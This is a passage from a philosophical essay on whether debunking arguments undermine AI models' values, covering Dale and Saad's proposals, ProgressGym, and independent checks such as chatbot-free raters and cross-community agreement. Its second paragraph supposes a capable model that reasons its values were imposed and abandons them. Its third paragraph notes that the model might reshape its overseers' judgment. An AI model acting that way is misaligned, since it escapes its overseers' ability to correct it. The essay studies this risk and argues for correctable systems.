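Few philosophers have applied debunking arguments to AI. Dale and Saad have, but they write mainly about evolution. If natural selection distorted some human values, a developer who trains a model to share human values passes on the distortion. They doubt that ordinary approval training would teach a model to handle this problem, since few people would base a high-stakes decision on an untrained adult's reaction to a debunking argument. Having models give the feedback may not help. A developer could split the evaluation among many copies of a model, but the issues in ethics and the theory of knowledge are so closely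 connected that judging them separately could distort the result.

Dale and Saad also expect capable models to come across such arguments on their own. A model that takes them seriously might reason that people chose its values, and that people often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. It might then reject those values, much as some children reject a strict religious upbringing. Withholding the arguments probably wouldn't work, because their premises are scattered throughout the training text.

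They recommend building models that err toward changing their values too little in response to such arguments, and whose mistakes human overseers can correct. They reason that a powerful system that wrongly abandoned good values could do irreversible harm, while people could correct one that was slow to improve. This advice also applies to the circularity argument, because that argument gives a model no better values to adopt. But the advice relies on overseers whose judgment the model has not reshaped.

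Dale and Saad also propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. Their example uses three copies of GPT-4, fine-tuned to argue as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. They recognize that members who debate might fall into groupthink, and suggest having them reason and vote separately.

Three copies of one model would not be independent even if they voted separately, because they would share any mistakes they learned before fine-tuning. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, but Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that such models also agree with one another more than human readers do. By the arithmetic for raters, agreement among three of them could provide little more evidence than one model's vote.

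### Where independent correction could come from

The remaining premise is that nobody has an independent way to check a model's values. Street can plausibly treat every human judgment as a product of evolution, because everyone's ancestors went through it. Language models are too recent to have shaped every human judgment. Several checks are therefore possible, though each can correct only some kinds of mistake.

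#### Text from before 2022

Text from before 2022 is largely free of models' influence. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of historical text, nearly all in English, dating from 1221 to 2022. They used it to train two models for each of nine centuries. They worry that AI trained on present-day opinion will entrench present-day moral mistakes, and they want it to learn from past changes such as the abolition of slavery.

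One of their tests simulates a closed loop. A historical model stands in for the people of a given century, and an AI system learns from its answers. The stand-in then trains on the AI system's output while moving toward the values of the next century. The researchers score the result by how closely the stand-in's values match those of the historical models, giving more weight to later centuries. This measures whether the AI system holds back historical change, but it relies on the assumption that later values are better, which is much of what someone defending a theory of moral progress would have to show.

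The historical models also carry modern influence. The researchers built them by further training Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and used GPT-4 to help select the sample conversations that taught them to follow instructions. A developer could instead train a model from scratch on old text alone and compare its verdicts with a current model's. Differences between the two would not by themselves show AI's influence, since people have also changed their minds since 2022 for unrelated reasons. Old text also offers little guidance on new questions, such as how much a lonely person should rely on a chatbot.

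#### Raters who do not use models

A developer can stop raters from copying from chatbots by having them work in a supervised room without their own devices. This doesn't undo the influence of raters' earlier conversations with chatbots, and in two experiments the effects of such conversations on specific moral judgments lasted at least two weeks. Recruiting people who have never used a chatbot would avoid that problem, but they probably differ from other people in age, education and outlook. It would be better to recruit ordinary users and pay a random half of them to give up chatbots for several months.

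Such a group could serve as a check even if it were too small to supply all of a developer's ratings. Suppose people who use chatbots prefer a certain kind of answer 55 percent of the time, and people who have given them up prefer it 50 percent of the time. About 1,560 independent comparisons from each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Christian and colleagues used roughly 100,000 comparisons to train one of their reward models, so a check of this size seems feasible. The check would miss any influence that reaches both groups, for example through articles and friends.

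#### Observed consequences

The results of following a moral view don't depend on how models or raters judge it. If a model recommends harsh sentences because they deter crime, and crime does not fall, the recommendation loses its support. Street allows for this kind of correction, since in reflective equilibrium we test value judgments against the facts as well as against one another.

But seeing a policy's consequences mostly corrects people's factual beliefs. Crime figures can show whether a punishment deters people, but not whether deterrence justifies making an example of someone. People also need values to decide which consequences are bad. If a model had persuaded them that prisoners' suffering doesn't matter, they would leave it out when judging whether the policy had worked.

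#### Agreement across separate communities

When three communities that each have a 70 percent chance of being right independently reach the same answer, their agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 12.7. Agreement among people who all copy one model with the same 70 percent chance multiplies the odds by only 2.3, however many people there are. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by asking people in places where few use its models or similar ones.

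If people who have never used a chatbot share a model's view, the view probably did not originate with models. Their agreement doesn't settle whether the view is a moral truth, though, because natural selection may explain why they agree. Street cites judgments that recur across cultures as evidence of natural selection.

Disagreement can be informative too, especially between people who otherwise think alike. Vavova imagines three people who all disagree with someone about abortion. The first shares the person's other moral views, the second shares few of them, and the third is a psychopath who shares none. Disagreement with the first gives the person the most reason for doubt, because the two have the most common ground for finding a mistake. Similarly, the most useful communities to check a model's values against would be ones that share most of its users' values but don't use the same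 chatbots.

#### Tasks with checkable answers

Mathematical proofs and computer code can be checked by programs whose results don't depend on raters' opinions. Training on such tasks therefore gives a model a steady supply of corrections that no earlier model's opinions have influenced. These corrections can help only partly with ethics. A proof checker can confirm that if causing needless pain is wrong and a farming practice causes needless pain, then the practice is wrong. Observation can help establish whether the practice causes pain and whether farmers could do without it, but neither method can establish that causing needless pain is wrong.

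Dale and Saad find the same limit with debunking arguments. They expect that a developer could fine-tune a model to check whether such an argument is logically valid, but judging its philosophical premises is harder. *Against Coercion* notes that even experts in ethics have no agreed list of values, so a developer has no agreed answers to train on. Practice on checkable tasks might still improve a model's moral reasoning by making it better at spotting contradictions and factual errors, though the same skill could also make it better at defending a mistaken value.
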